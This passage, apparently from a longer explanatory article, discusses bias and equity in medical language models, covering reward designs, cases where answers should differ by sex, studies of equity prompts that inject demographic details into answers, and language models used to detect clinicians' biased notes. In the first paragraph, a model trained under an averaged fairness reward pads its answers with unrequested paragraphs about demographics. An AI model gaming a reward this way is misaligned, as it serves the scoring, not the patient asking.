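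Developers could also reward answers that meet equity criteria, such as suggesting care the patient can afford. Explicit criteria reduced bias when Isley and colleagues used them to score university applications, but Demir and colleagues used their rubric to judge answers, not to train the model. Equity criteria could also encourage padding. When Demir and colleagues tried an alternative reward that averaged an answer's scores under both versions of the question, the model added unrequested paragraphs about demographics.

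### When the answers should differ

Suppose a 25-year-old woman has sudden pain low in her abdomen. The cause could be an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding, so a good answer will mention a pregnancy test. Training that rewards identical answers for men and women could remove this advice from her answer or add it to the answer for a man with the same pain.

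Poulain and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend checking which questions have the same right answer for everyone. They note that race should not change a patient's pain relief, but sex clearly matters for complications of pregnancy. Demir and colleagues had a language model apply a policy developed with experts to 1,144 pairs of HealthBench questions. It labelled 881 pairs as needing the same answer, 87 as needing different answers and 176 as acceptable either way. The researchers acknowledge that such labels are open to dispute. When they trained a model on all three kinds of question but equalised rewards only for pairs that needed the same answer, the model kept the quality of its answers where identity mattered.

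General instructions to be unbiased can make a model worse at recognising differences between groups that matter. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 16,000 questions, half of which involved a real or morally relevant difference between groups. Adding such instructions made three large models worse at recognising these differences in nearly every test. For example, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation might now say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged attention to differences led models to report differences where there were none. The questions covered law, religion and work, not medicine, and the models date from 2024.

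Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, measured a related side effect in medicine by giving 47 models 2,000 exam questions with and without a sentence asking them to consider equity. The share of answers that mentioned demographic details absent from the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1% when the sentence was added. A sentence of similar length about careful reasoning had far less effect.

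Most of the additions were harmless statements about populations, but some came with a wrong answer. One question described a 40-year-old woman with a painless swelling in her neck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis until the prompt mentioned disparities affecting minorities. The question did not give her race, but the model then considered disease rates in Black and Hispanic women and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

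Overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%, but an automated judge classified 2.4% of responses as having answers changed by the added details, nearly always for the worse. Those changes alone would have lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points. The judge may therefore have attributed to the details some mistakes the models would have made anyway, or the equity sentence may have improved other answers. The exam questions had fixed answers, so the test could not show whether the sentence would help a real patient who struggles to afford care.

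### Using language models to find human bias

Pierson and colleagues, who include Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan from the 2019 study, say language models could promote equity by searching clinical notes for signs of bias among doctors, as well as by widening access to information. They cite a 2022 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that doctors used negative terms such as "difficult" more often for Black patients than for white patients.

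Earlier searches for biased language often looked for particular words. A language model can also consider context, which matters because "difficult" might describe a patient or a vein. Pierson and colleagues cite Harrigian and colleagues (2023), who used language models to identify stigmatising language in medical records, including doubts about whether patients were telling the truth. Pierson and colleagues accept that the models have biases of their own but argue that these models can still help diagnose bias in people.

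This evidence supports using language models to detect bias, but it does not show that detection improves care. A hospital would still have to act on the results and have people check a sample from each group, as with any automated judge.

Language models can also turn clinical notes into structured data. Researchers often read notes by hand to find out whether patients have housing, work or insurance, but Pierson and colleagues cite evidence that language models can extract clinical information from few examples. This could extend the 2019 repair to other risk scores. Where billing codes contain no good measure of need, a model might find symptoms or missed treatment in the notes. Developers could use these to build a better label, though it would still miss anything doctors didn't write down.

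Pierson and colleagues doubt that the market will pay enough for tools that mainly serve disadvantaged patients. They want governments to support such tools through research grants and public purchasing, and they want the tools tested on real questions from the people they are meant to help.
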